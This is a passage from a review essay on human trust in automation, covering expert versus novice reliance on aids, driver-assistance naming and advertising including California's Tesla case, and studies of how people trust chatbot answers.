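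More surprisingly, the expert screeners agreed with the aid more often than the students did. When it warned of a weapon, screeners stopped the bag 76% of the time and students 58%. When it showed no target, screeners passed the bag 96% of the time and students 88%. The two groups' trust ratings did not differ reliably, averaging 4.3 out of 7 for screeners and 4.0 for students. Chavaillaz and colleagues note that the screeners' rates were close to the aid's actual reliability, which they give as 75% for warnings and 100% for the "no target" message. They suggest that experience helped the screeners estimate that reliability.

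A simpler explanation is that the screeners could see the weapons. These rates count every answer that matched the aid, even if the person would have given it anyway. The groups without the aid make it possible to estimate how often that would have happened. Their average scores for d′ and for response bias, c, convert into percentages as follows:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of z. A higher c means that a person is slower to stop a bag. The estimates below for warnings assume that three-quarters of them concerned bags with a weapon.

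| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the bag when the aid showed no target | 96% | 88% |
| Estimate for the same bags without the aid | 94% | 89% |
| Stopped the bag when the aid gave a warning | 76% | 58% |
| Estimate for the same bags without the aid | 59% | 39% |

When the aid showed no target, both groups answered much as they would have without it. Its warnings shifted answers by about 17 percentage points among screeners and 19 among students. The aid therefore affected the two groups about equally, and the screeners' skill can account for the gap between the groups. These rough figures come from group averages and leave out three screeners who kept the aid off throughout. Still, they make it doubtful that the screeners' 76% reflects a good estimate of the aid's reliability, and the figure may be close to 75% by coincidence.

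Trust ratings predicted how often students agreed with a warning (r = 0.56), but not how often screeners did (r = −0.06). The evidence is weak because the samples were small, with 15 students and 12 screeners. Still, the difference would make sense, because someone who cannot judge the image has little besides trust to base a decision on.

Experience only partly protects users when an aid is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among very experienced ones.

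Experience may make pilots more prone to some errors. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than less experienced ones. Riley had earlier given the same kind of task to 30 students and 34 pilots, and found that the pilots relied on automation more. A pilot who has watched an autopilot work on thousands of flights has good reason to trust it and little reason to keep looking for faults, and task skill doesn't help with a fault the pilot never looks for. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and it affects experts as well as novices.

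Experts can also rely too little on automation. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to algorithmic advice than lay people did, and that this made their forecasts less accurate. One likely reason is self-confidence, which is appropriate when experts are better at the task than the system. The screeners, for example, rated their confidence at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 4.4 among the students, and their detection scores justified the difference. But forecasters may wait months for feedback, so they can go on believing they are more accurate than the algorithm even when they are not.

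### What understanding of the system adds

The screeners were skilled at their task but had never used this aid. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed British railway signallers at work, all 21 of whom had at least five years' experience with a system called Automated Route Setting. It sets routes for trains according to the timetable and determines which goes first when some are late. It does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience. They can switch it off, disable it on one stretch of track, or set a route before it does.

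A researcher recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes. On average, signallers spent 48% of their time only monitoring and 9% intervening. The time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%, and signallers at the same workstation differed even though the traffic was nearly identical.

Balfe and colleagues then compared the signallers who intervened least with those who intervened most. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions, rated it as more predictable, and trusted it more. The groups did not differ on any of the three statements about the system's competence. Balfe and colleagues therefore suggest that understanding may matter more than competence in real safety-critical systems, contrary to the laboratory findings.

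That conclusion goes further than the data. The signallers all agreed that the system performed well in normal running, and they all strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. A belief that everyone shares cannot explain why some people intervene more than others. Muir and Moray varied the pump's competence in their simulated dairy, so they could detect its effect. Both results could be right. Competence may have a large effect when people see it differently, and understanding may help to explain the differences that remain once they agree on it.

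The study also relied on the signallers' own ratings of how well they understood the system, and it did not record whether their interventions were necessary. Signallers who found the system easy to understand also spent more time on things other than signalling, which Balfe and colleagues think could lead to complacency. One signaller intervened far more in one of two observations than in the other, although the workstation was running smoothly both times, so ninety minutes may be too short to classify a person.

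The signallers' overall trust in the system was only neutral, and most considered themselves more competent than it, yet they seldom switched it off. They used it for normal traffic and expected little of it during disruption. This shared pattern may be the study's best evidence of calibration. Lee and See call it specificity, and a single trust score would not have shown it.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when training leaves a system out. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on a single sensor, and Boeing did not describe it in the pilots' manuals. In October 2018, a false reading activated it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the crew lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

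These airline pilots had licences, recurrent checks, a colleague beside them and a written procedure for a stabiliser that moves when it should not. But the Lion Air pilots could not have calibrated their trust in MCAS, because they did not know it existed. Incident reporting also failed to warn them. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before and stopped it by cutting power to the stabiliser motor, but did not mention this in their written report.

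After the Lion Air crash, Boeing alerted airlines to the problem and referred pilots to the existing procedure. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, as the procedure required, but still could not regain control. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this was abuse of automation by its designers rather than misuse by its operators, and better training would not have made the design acceptable. Before letting the aircraft fly again, the US regulator required Boeing to make the software compare two sensors and required pilots to rehearse the failure in a simulator.

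### How much skill, knowledge and supervision contribute

Task skill is the best-supported protection against wrong advice. Screeners without an aid outperformed students with one, and very experienced radiologists rejected wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners did. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of training, because the experienced people also differed in other ways. Skill also helps little when people have stopped checking, or when they are too confident in their own skill to accept good advice.

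The strongest evidence on system knowledge is narrower but experimental. The Berlin participants had all practised the task by hand and received the same warning, so the large difference at the first missed alarm probably came from having seen the aid fail. Knowing in general that it could fail was not enough. The railway study suggests the same for experienced staff, but it found only a correlation.

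Supervision is the hardest to assess. A second person at the controls does not reliably remove automation bias, and reporting can break down just when the next crew needs it. But operators usually practise rare failures, and keep practising after they feel competent, because an employer or regulator requires it. Much of supervision's value may therefore lie in maintaining skill and knowledge. If so, that value will appear as an effect of expertise in studies that compare experts with novices.

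## How names, advertising and design shape what consumers expect

An airline decides what its pilots learn about an autopilot before they first use it, but nobody does this for people who buy a car with partial driving automation. Buyers form their expectations from the system's name, its advertising, other people's stories, the dashboard display and the last car they drove. Any of these can give them a wrong mental model before the system has made an error, and they have no instructor to check it.

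### What drivers infer from a name

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, tested how much people infer from a name alone in a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers in 2018 (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). The survey covered five names then used for partial driving automation: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, which Audi and Acura both used. Each driver answered questions about two randomly chosen names, so about 800 people judged each one. Interviewers asked whether certain behaviours would be safe while the system was on, without mentioning its maker or describing the system.

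According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of the people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other names, the figure was 33% or lower. People asked about Autopilot were also the most likely to think it would be safe to look at scenery, read a book, talk on a phone or text. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

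With about 800 answers per name and names assigned at random, chance and differences between respondents are both unlikely to explain a gap of 15 percentage points. But many respondents probably knew that Autopilot was Tesla's and had heard stories about Teslas driving themselves, so the survey measured the effect of the name together with its reputation. Most answers reflect expectations formed before any use, because few respondents had driven a car with such a system.

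The word "autopilot" may mislead the public because it comes from aviation. Pilots learn in training that an autopilot needs watching, but passengers know only that the aircraft seems to fly itself. A name that gives trained operators a fairly accurate mental model can therefore give everyday users a poor one.

A name can also lead people to expect too little. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, provided they watch the road, but at most a third of the people asked about that name thought this would be safe. A low percentage in Teoh's survey therefore does not always mean that people understood the system well.

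### What regular users believe

IIHS later surveyed 604 regular users of three of these systems by phone and online: 200 used Super Cruise, 202 used Autopilot and 202 used ProPILOT Assist. It released the results in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), and Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli published the journal version, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, in 2024. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things, such as eating or texting, with the system on than when driving unassisted. None of these cars is self-driving, but the groups differed greatly in whether they were comfortable treating them as if they were.

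| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable treating the car as self-driving | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Hands off the wheel for long periods | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Name or advertising | TV adverts show drivers clapping along to a song | Name recalls the systems in airliners | Name suggests assistance |
| If the driver steers | Lane centring pauses, then resumes | Lane centring switches off | Lane centring stays on |
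| Owners | Mostly men, most over 50 | Mostly men, a quarter under 35 | Men and women about equally, ages more evenly spread |

Teoh's survey would predict a different order for the first two groups. Autopilot inspired the most confidence in people who knew only a system's name, but Super Cruise users were the most comfortable treating their car as self-driving. If the two samples were random, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between them would run from about 1 to 21 percentage points, so its size is uncertain. Even so, the name is unlikely to be the main reason for the high figure among Super Cruise users.

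Hands-free driving may explain it better. A driver with free hands can pick up a phone more easily, and may take the feature as a sign that the maker trusts the system. The adverts could strengthen that impression without containing anything false. They show drivers with their hands off the wheel, which Super Cruise allows, but a viewer may conclude that drivers don't have to pay attention either.

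The owners may also have differed before they bought their cars, since someone eager to let a car drive has a reason to choose the one sold as hands-free. The survey also left out owners who had tried the system and stopped using it, so it probably overstates trust among all buyers. Mueller and colleagues warn that the three populations differ and that the results may not generalise.

A larger survey would not solve this problem. Researchers could adjust for age and sex by comparing, say, men over 50 in each group. But they could not separate the effects of design, name and advertising in this way, because each system has only one design, one name and one advertising history, and all three change together from one group to the next. Asking owners which adverts they had seen would help only a little, since people who already like a system may remember its adverts better.

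### The same car under two descriptions

Singer and Jenness avoided the problem by giving everyone the same car. Their study for the AAA Foundation, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), involved 90 licensed drivers from the Washington, D.C. area who had never driven with partial driving automation. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised the system's capabilities and convenience, and half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limitations and the driver's responsibility. Both names referred to Cadillac's Super Cruise. Neither version contained anything false or left out important safety information. According to a U.S. Department of Transportation summary, the team assigned people to the versions at random and taught them with a printed guide, a video or an in-person lesson.

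The AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe that the car could detect and respond to a construction worker standing in the road, or to a vehicle drifting into its lane from the side. The car could do neither, which was stated in all the materials. The group was also more willing to do risky things while using the system, such as talking on a phone.

Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher in the passenger seat. The AutonoDrive group spent more time with their hands away from the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so this was not necessarily misuse. It is more worrying that they were also more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system disengaged unexpectedly. At the 60 mph speed limit, a car travels 440 feet (134 metres) in five seconds.

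Everyone used the same car and was randomly assigned a description of it, so neither the car's design nor the kind of person who buys it can explain these differences. The name and the emphasis changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. With about 45 people in each group, it also gives only a rough idea of the size of the combined effect. But it shows that an accurate description can produce overtrust, even when it includes the necessary warnings. Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some grew.

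It is harder to establish how often real advertising has this effect. The Business Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety* describes a survey published in July 2026 by Economist Enterprise, a division of The Economist Group. The survey covered more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, and two-thirds of them believed that advertising overstated what these systems can do. 30% chose misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the main cause of safety problems.

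The Italian brake maker Brembo paid for the survey. The finding that drivers are a bigger danger than mechanical problems suits a brake maker, though Brembo has no obvious interest in the result about advertising. The bigger limitation is that the survey collected opinions. It shows that concern about advertising is common among people who work in transport, but it did not test any adverts on consumers.

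### Other people, displays and previous cars

Tesla has reached customers mainly through its website, social media, events and the posts of its chief executive, Elon Musk, rather than through conventional adverts. At a 2025 trial in Miami, the engineering professor Missy Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, told jurors that claims about Teslas driving without human involvement can encourage complacency and give people a false understanding of the car. According to Insurance Journal's *Tesla to Fight California's Claim It Overhypes Autopilot* (2025), Tesla's lawyers replied that such claims were about the future. A buyer who hears only a short clip may not distinguish what the car can do now from what Tesla expects it to do later.

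Other owners can correct the maker's account or add to the confusion. In a post for LSE Business Review, Koskinen and colleagues describe their analysis of forum threads in which Tesla owners discussed unexpected behaviour by Autopilot. Some blamed the driver for not reading the manual and learning about the "known" bugs. Others blamed the technology or overly optimistic marketing. A newcomer could learn about real limitations from these threads, but Tesla updates the software often, so an old post may describe a different version from the reader's. Negative reports can also lower trust. Owners who had lost confidence in Autopilot drew on other people's information as well as their own experience, and some had stopped using it.

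The dashboard is another source of information, but drivers can misread it. In a second IIHS study reported in 2019, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's position in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. One icon turns green when the car detects a vehicle ahead and grey when it does not, so grey may mean either that the road is clear or that the system has not detected a vehicle that is there. Almost everyone understood the display when the car had detected another vehicle. Most struggled when the vehicle ahead was still out of range, even those who had received a short introduction to the icons. Without that introduction, most also had trouble telling when lane centring was inactive.

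Experience with a similar car can also mislead drivers. Suppose someone used to ProPILOT Assist borrows a Tesla with Autopilot and steers around a pothole. Lane centring would have stayed on in their own car, but it switches off in the Tesla. A driver who misses the signal may wait for the car to follow the next bend, because their mental model is accurate for their own car but not for the Tesla.

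### California's case against Tesla

In 2022, California tried to change consumers' expectations by passing a law against names or descriptions of driver assistance that would lead a reasonable person to believe a car is self-driving. According to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*, legislators drafted it partly because of Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving".

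California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a statement, mainly on Tesla's website, that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge sided with the department, which adopted the findings in December 2025. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) concludes that both names were misleading and broke state law.

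Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, an article openly critical of Tesla, quotes the judge as placing "Autopilot" in "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading through ambiguity, but calling "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The Daily Dot reports that the judge thought a reasonable consumer would probably believe a car with Full Self-Driving capability could travel safely without a driver's constant attention.

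The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would not be suspended. By then Tesla had sued to reverse the decision and regain the use of both names.

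Tesla's main argument is that buyers knew its cars were not autonomous. In a court filing quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), the company says nobody could buy or use these features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" to that effect. The AutonoDrive experiment weakens this argument because its participants were also told explicitly what the car could not do, and an optimistic presentation still made them more likely to believe it could do those things.

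Tesla also points out that no customer complained in the case. KTVU's *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing* adds that some owners at charging stations in San Jose said they had never been misled. But a driver who overestimates the car and has not yet crashed has no reason to complain. According to Electrek, Tesla's own poll found that the names left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused. If so, a large minority of buyers are driving with a wrong idea of what their car can do.

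A separate lawsuit shows how hard it is to establish what consumers learned. California buyers accuse Tesla of misrepresenting whether its cars have the hardware needed for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled in October 2026 that they could not sue as a class, because they could not show that all of them had seen the statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was false. Drivers have asked the full court to take up the case, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. An airline can produce a record of what each pilot learned about an autopilot, but nobody has a comparable record for car buyers.

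### Fluent answers from chatbots

A chatbot's answers shape what people expect of it. When a person gives a clear, detailed and confident answer about an illness, the listener has some reason to think they know the subject, because most people find such an answer hard to fake. A chatbot can write just as fluently when it is wrong. People who judge it as they would judge a person will therefore trust it too much, and many rely on it heavily from the first question.

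In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with answers and explanations from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

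The researchers then changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. People's estimates became more accurate, which Lee and See would call better calibration, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which they would call better resolution. The experiment did not test whether sounding human matters apart from length and expressed confidence. The models were older than those now in use, so the size of the error may have changed, but people still have to judge many answers by their wording.

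### Stated distrust of AI

Many people nevertheless say that they distrust AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Only 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% used AI regularly. The share willing to trust AI was 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones.

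These results suggest that the public does not simply believe whatever a machine produces. They are less reassuring about reliance, because at least 20% of respondents used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. They may have found it convenient, or their work may have required it. People can also distrust AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Respondents had more confidence in its technical ability than in its safety and security, so someone who worries about what a chatbot does with their data may still believe its answer about chest pain.

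## What everyday use teaches about a system's errors

Use sometimes corrects people who trust a system too much, such as a buyer who overestimates a steering system or a reader who takes a chatbot's fluent answer for a true one. But an error can lower people's trust only if it happens while they are using the system, they notice it, and they trace it to the system. Someone who never finds out that a chatbot invented a drug interaction learns nothing from the error, and neither does a driver who blames the wind when the steering system lets the car drift towards the verge.

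### The chance of noticing an error

Suppose a system makes an error in a share e of its uses, and the user notices a share d of those errors. The chance that the user notices at least one error in n uses is

1 − (1 − e·d)^n

Here e·d is the chance that a use contains an error the user notices, so (1 − e·d)^n is the chance that the user notices no errors in n uses.

Suppose two people each use a system 50 times, and both systems are wrong 5% of the time. One person is a trainee in a simulator, where an instructor points out most errors. The other is at home, asking a chatbot questions whose answers they cannot check.

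| | Trainee with an instructor | Home user who cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors noticed (d) | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that at least one error occurs | 92% | 92% |
| Chance of noticing at least one error | 90% | 22% |
| Error rate that the person sees | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Uses needed for a 90% chance of noticing one | About 50 | About 460 |

Long use is a poor substitute for feedback, as these illustrative inputs show. The home user will very probably receive a wrong answer and probably not notice it. Even after hundreds of uses, this person sees an error rate of 0.5% instead of the actual 5%. They could reasonably conclude that the chatbot is right 99.5% of the time, and further use would make them more confident in that wrong figure.

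The formula also assumes that uses are independent, which is rarely true. A chatbot that is weak on tax law may make several errors in one evening of tax questions, and a person who misses the first will probably miss the rest. If the average rates stay the same, this clustering makes a person less likely to notice any error at all.

The formula also doesn't account for what users blame for an error. If the home user attributes only half of the errors they notice to the chatbot, and the rest to a badly worded question, the 22% falls to 12%. Professional training improves every part of the calculation, because the instructor stages failures, points them out and explains their cause.

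### Limits that drivers never meet

A driver can notice some errors without an instructor. For example, adaptive cruise control may fail to slow for a vehicle that its sensors have lost, and the driver will see the gap closing. Beggiato and Krems used adaptive cruise control in a 2013 experiment on how experience changes a first impression. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, describes how 51 people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times in six weeks. They all used the same system, but one group had read a correct description of it, another had read an idealised description that left out the problems, and the third had read about extra problems that never occurred.

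With experience, all three groups' mental models moved towards that of the correctly informed group. Trust, however, rose steadily among drivers who had read the correct account. It also rose among those who had read about extra problems, though it started lower. Among those who had read the idealised account, trust fell from drive to drive and did not recover. All the drivers met the same failures, so the failures alone cannot explain the loss of trust. People seem to have minded failures much less when they knew about them beforehand.

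The drivers also had a visual side task, and how much of it they did showed how watchful they were. Correctly informed drivers did less of it in situations the system might not handle. Drivers who had read the idealised account cut back only after they had first encountered the problem. Those who had read about problems that never occurred were already less watchful for them by the second drive.

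In the simulator, this fading made people's mental models more accurate, because the extra problems were fictitious. Beggiato's on-road study of 15 drivers found the same fading, but there the limits were real. According to the dissertation, trust settled after 185 km, or three and a half hours of driving. If a real limitation appears on average once in 1,000 km, only about 17% of drivers would meet it in the first 185 km, so most would come to trust the system without having seen it fail in that way. Those drivers would have little way to tell a true warning about a rare problem from a false one.

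Drivers do not reliably come to understand a system better by owning it longer. *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2022) tracked new owners' understanding of adaptive cruise control, an advanced driver assistance system (ADAS), over their first six months. According to AAA's 2022 fact sheet on the study, drivers who began with good knowledge improved, but those who began with poor knowledge did not, and some of them understood the system less well at the end. Some of the drivers with poor knowledge were also highly confident, so they had little reason to open the manual.

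*Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality*, a simulator study also done for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, found that drivers did learn over four sessions. One group met only routine situations that adaptive cruise control could not handle, while another also met rare ones, and understanding improved in both. These drivers most likely differed from the owners because the experimenters made sure the difficult situations happened, whereas an owner who drives the same quiet road to work may meet none for months.

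It is less clear how much a better mental model helps in an emergency. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that drivers' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, while their trust in it had no effect. But in the six-month study, owners' mental model scores did not predict how they responded to difficult situations in a final simulator session. Both samples were small (the 2015 study had 26 participants), so neither result is conclusive. If the 2015 finding is right, a driver whose trust is reasonable on average may still react badly because they do not know which situations to watch for.

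### Chatbots with a known record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) controlled both a chatbot's error rate and the feedback in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. The questions were hard to get right by intuition. One asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting.

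Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to the adviser's answer.

In Experiment 1, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 advised 123 psychology undergraduates at one American university. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers told it which answer to defend and explicitly allowed it to say false things. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who weren't told the correct answers. In both experiments, the last question was the one the student had felt least sure about, either among those they had answered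 correctly or among those they had answered incorrectly.

In Experiment 3, a stricter test, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The last question was always one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average), so the chatbot always argued for a false answer at the end, even if it had been right until then. Some students saw only a one-line hint from the chatbot instead of having a conversation with it. The figures below are for students who had conversations.

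| Share who adopted the chatbot's last answer | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their own answer, chatbot right four times | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure of their own answer, chatbot wrong four times | 61% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, chatbot right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Confident and correct, chatbot wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

After discussing four questions with a chatbot, students who received feedback relied on it much less if it had been wrong every time. Students who received no feedback trusted its fifth answer about as readily whether it had been wrong or right about the first four. The difference between those two groups, between 38% and 48%, was small enough to be chance.

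Of the students who had seen their chatbot proved right four times, 67% then gave up a correct answer when the chatbot advised a wrong one, compared with 38% of those who had received the same good advice without confirmation. Feedback helped people tell a good adviser from a bad one, but it did not help them spot a good adviser's one bad answer. In Lee and See's terms, it improved calibration to the adviser's record but did little for resolution.

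Some students also resisted a false answer without becoming warier of the chatbot. During the first four conversations in Experiment 3, among students who disagreed with the chatbot and received no feedback, it persuaded 81% when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. This resistance did not carry over to the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. If so, users who notice a possible error need someone to confirm it before they become warier of the system.

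That caution was partly justified, because these students were often wrong when they were confident. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The figure would be lower for everyday matters, because the researchers had picked questions that mislead people. Still, someone who judges a chatbot by their own beliefs will sometimes count a right answer as an error, and the formula for noticing errors doesn't account for this.

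Experiment 4 tested American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37, instead of students. It compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. When participants disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, they came to agree with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human 50% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and falls with evidence of errors, instead of building up with good experience. However, one exploratory comparison suggests that a good record can increase trust, as the chatbot's success rose from 74% to 90%.

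The experiments measured reliance more directly than trust, and the two could differ. In Experiment 1, students rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong chatbot's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% adopted its last answer. They were unable to say why it had been wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. A person might double-check a careless adviser but stop consulting a dishonest one.

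These results may not fully apply outside the laboratory. No commercial chatbot is wrong every time, and few are instructed to defend false claims. An ordinary error might come with a weaker argument or a hint of doubt that an alert user could notice. The students also earned nothing for being right, were not allowed to look anything up, and had all five conversations in one sitting. At home, they could have looked up the sourdough problem in a minute. But four errors out of four is about as strong a clue as a user could get, and people who miss it are unlikely to detect a 5% error rate unaided.

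### What people do in real conversations

Records of real chats show how often users question answers outside experiments. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges from two collections. Each exchange consisted of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified the replies to these answers as accepting the answer, checking it (such as by asking for a source) or challenging it (such as by offering a correction). Users visibly checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers.

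This percentage does not estimate d, because Biswas and Lin did not determine which answers were wrong. Some challenges will have been mistaken, and many of the accepted answers were presumably right. They also could not see checks made outside the chat, so a user who looks up a dosage on a hospital's website and then asks the next question counts as accepting the answer. One human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges that the model identified, but nobody measured how many it missed.

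There is little other evidence on outside checks. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a survey by the consulting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users said they regularly verified AI-generated content. If that is roughly right, hidden checking does happen, but most users don't do it regularly.

Another weakness of checking inside the chat is that a user who asks "Are you sure?" gets a second answer from the system that may have made the error, not ground-truth feedback. A link to an independent page would be better, but only 1.33% of the answers in the main sample contained a web address. Appeals to research, experts or some other authority were detected in 31.9%, though a small audit suggested that about a third of those detections were false. The figure for links may be too low, because users may have seen links on the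 screen that the collections did not keep. For Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, the released records showed web addresses in just 0.5% of answers, and many of its answers that appeared to cite a source had no address preserved.

How often users questioned answers also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than when they wanted help with writing (5%). One plausible reason is that technical work often gives users clear signs of error, such as a program that won't run, which they don't get from a dull paragraph or a false statement about history.

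Ryser and colleagues asked 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about errors they had noticed. Of these, 68% said they had come across an invented or false answer, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." That is the right answer for someone who is unlikely to notice an error (a low d), because noticing no errors is then weak evidence that there were none.

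About half of the users (49%) said such errors had not changed their trust, while 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a large one. People can learn about a system's errors without trusting it less. Most of these users already knew that chatbots invent things, and the cruise-control drivers also kept trusting a system whose failures they expected. A few people seem to have lost trust during the survey itself, when it showed them an example of an invented answer. One of them wrote that every answer they had ever received now made them feel insecure. The survey gave these users feedback that months of use had not. However, the researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the sample probably knew more about chatbots than the general public.

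### When users cannot judge the answer

Medicine is a hard case because few people can tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report an Oxford-led trial in which 1,298 British adults read scenarios about someone falling ill at home. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

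The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

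People with a chatbot did no better than the comparison group at choosing a course of action, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The comparison group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Part of the loss came from users leaving out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message lacked information needed for a correct answer. But the models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, depending on the model, and many users did not include it in their final answer.

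Users had trouble picking out the correct conditions from the chatbot's suggestions. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. If everything they listed came from the chat, they kept about 69% of the right suggestions and 56% of the wrong ones. These figures roughly correspond to r and w, the rates of following right and wrong advice, and the 13-point gap shows how little users could tell the two apart. Some users will have added their own ideas, so the true rates may differ.

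Low task skill therefore led users to drop good suggestions (disuse) as well as keep bad ones (misuse), so the trial is not simply evidence of overtrust. The trial did not measure learning, because each person worked through at most two scenarios and nobody was really ill. A patient at home eventually gets some feedback by recovering or getting worse, but many illnesses clear up whatever the patient does, so a recovery may make bad advice seem right.

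Users can miss an error when they see only one answer. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers could compare the two answers, but the person told to lie down saw only that advice, which would have sounded reasonable for a bad headache.

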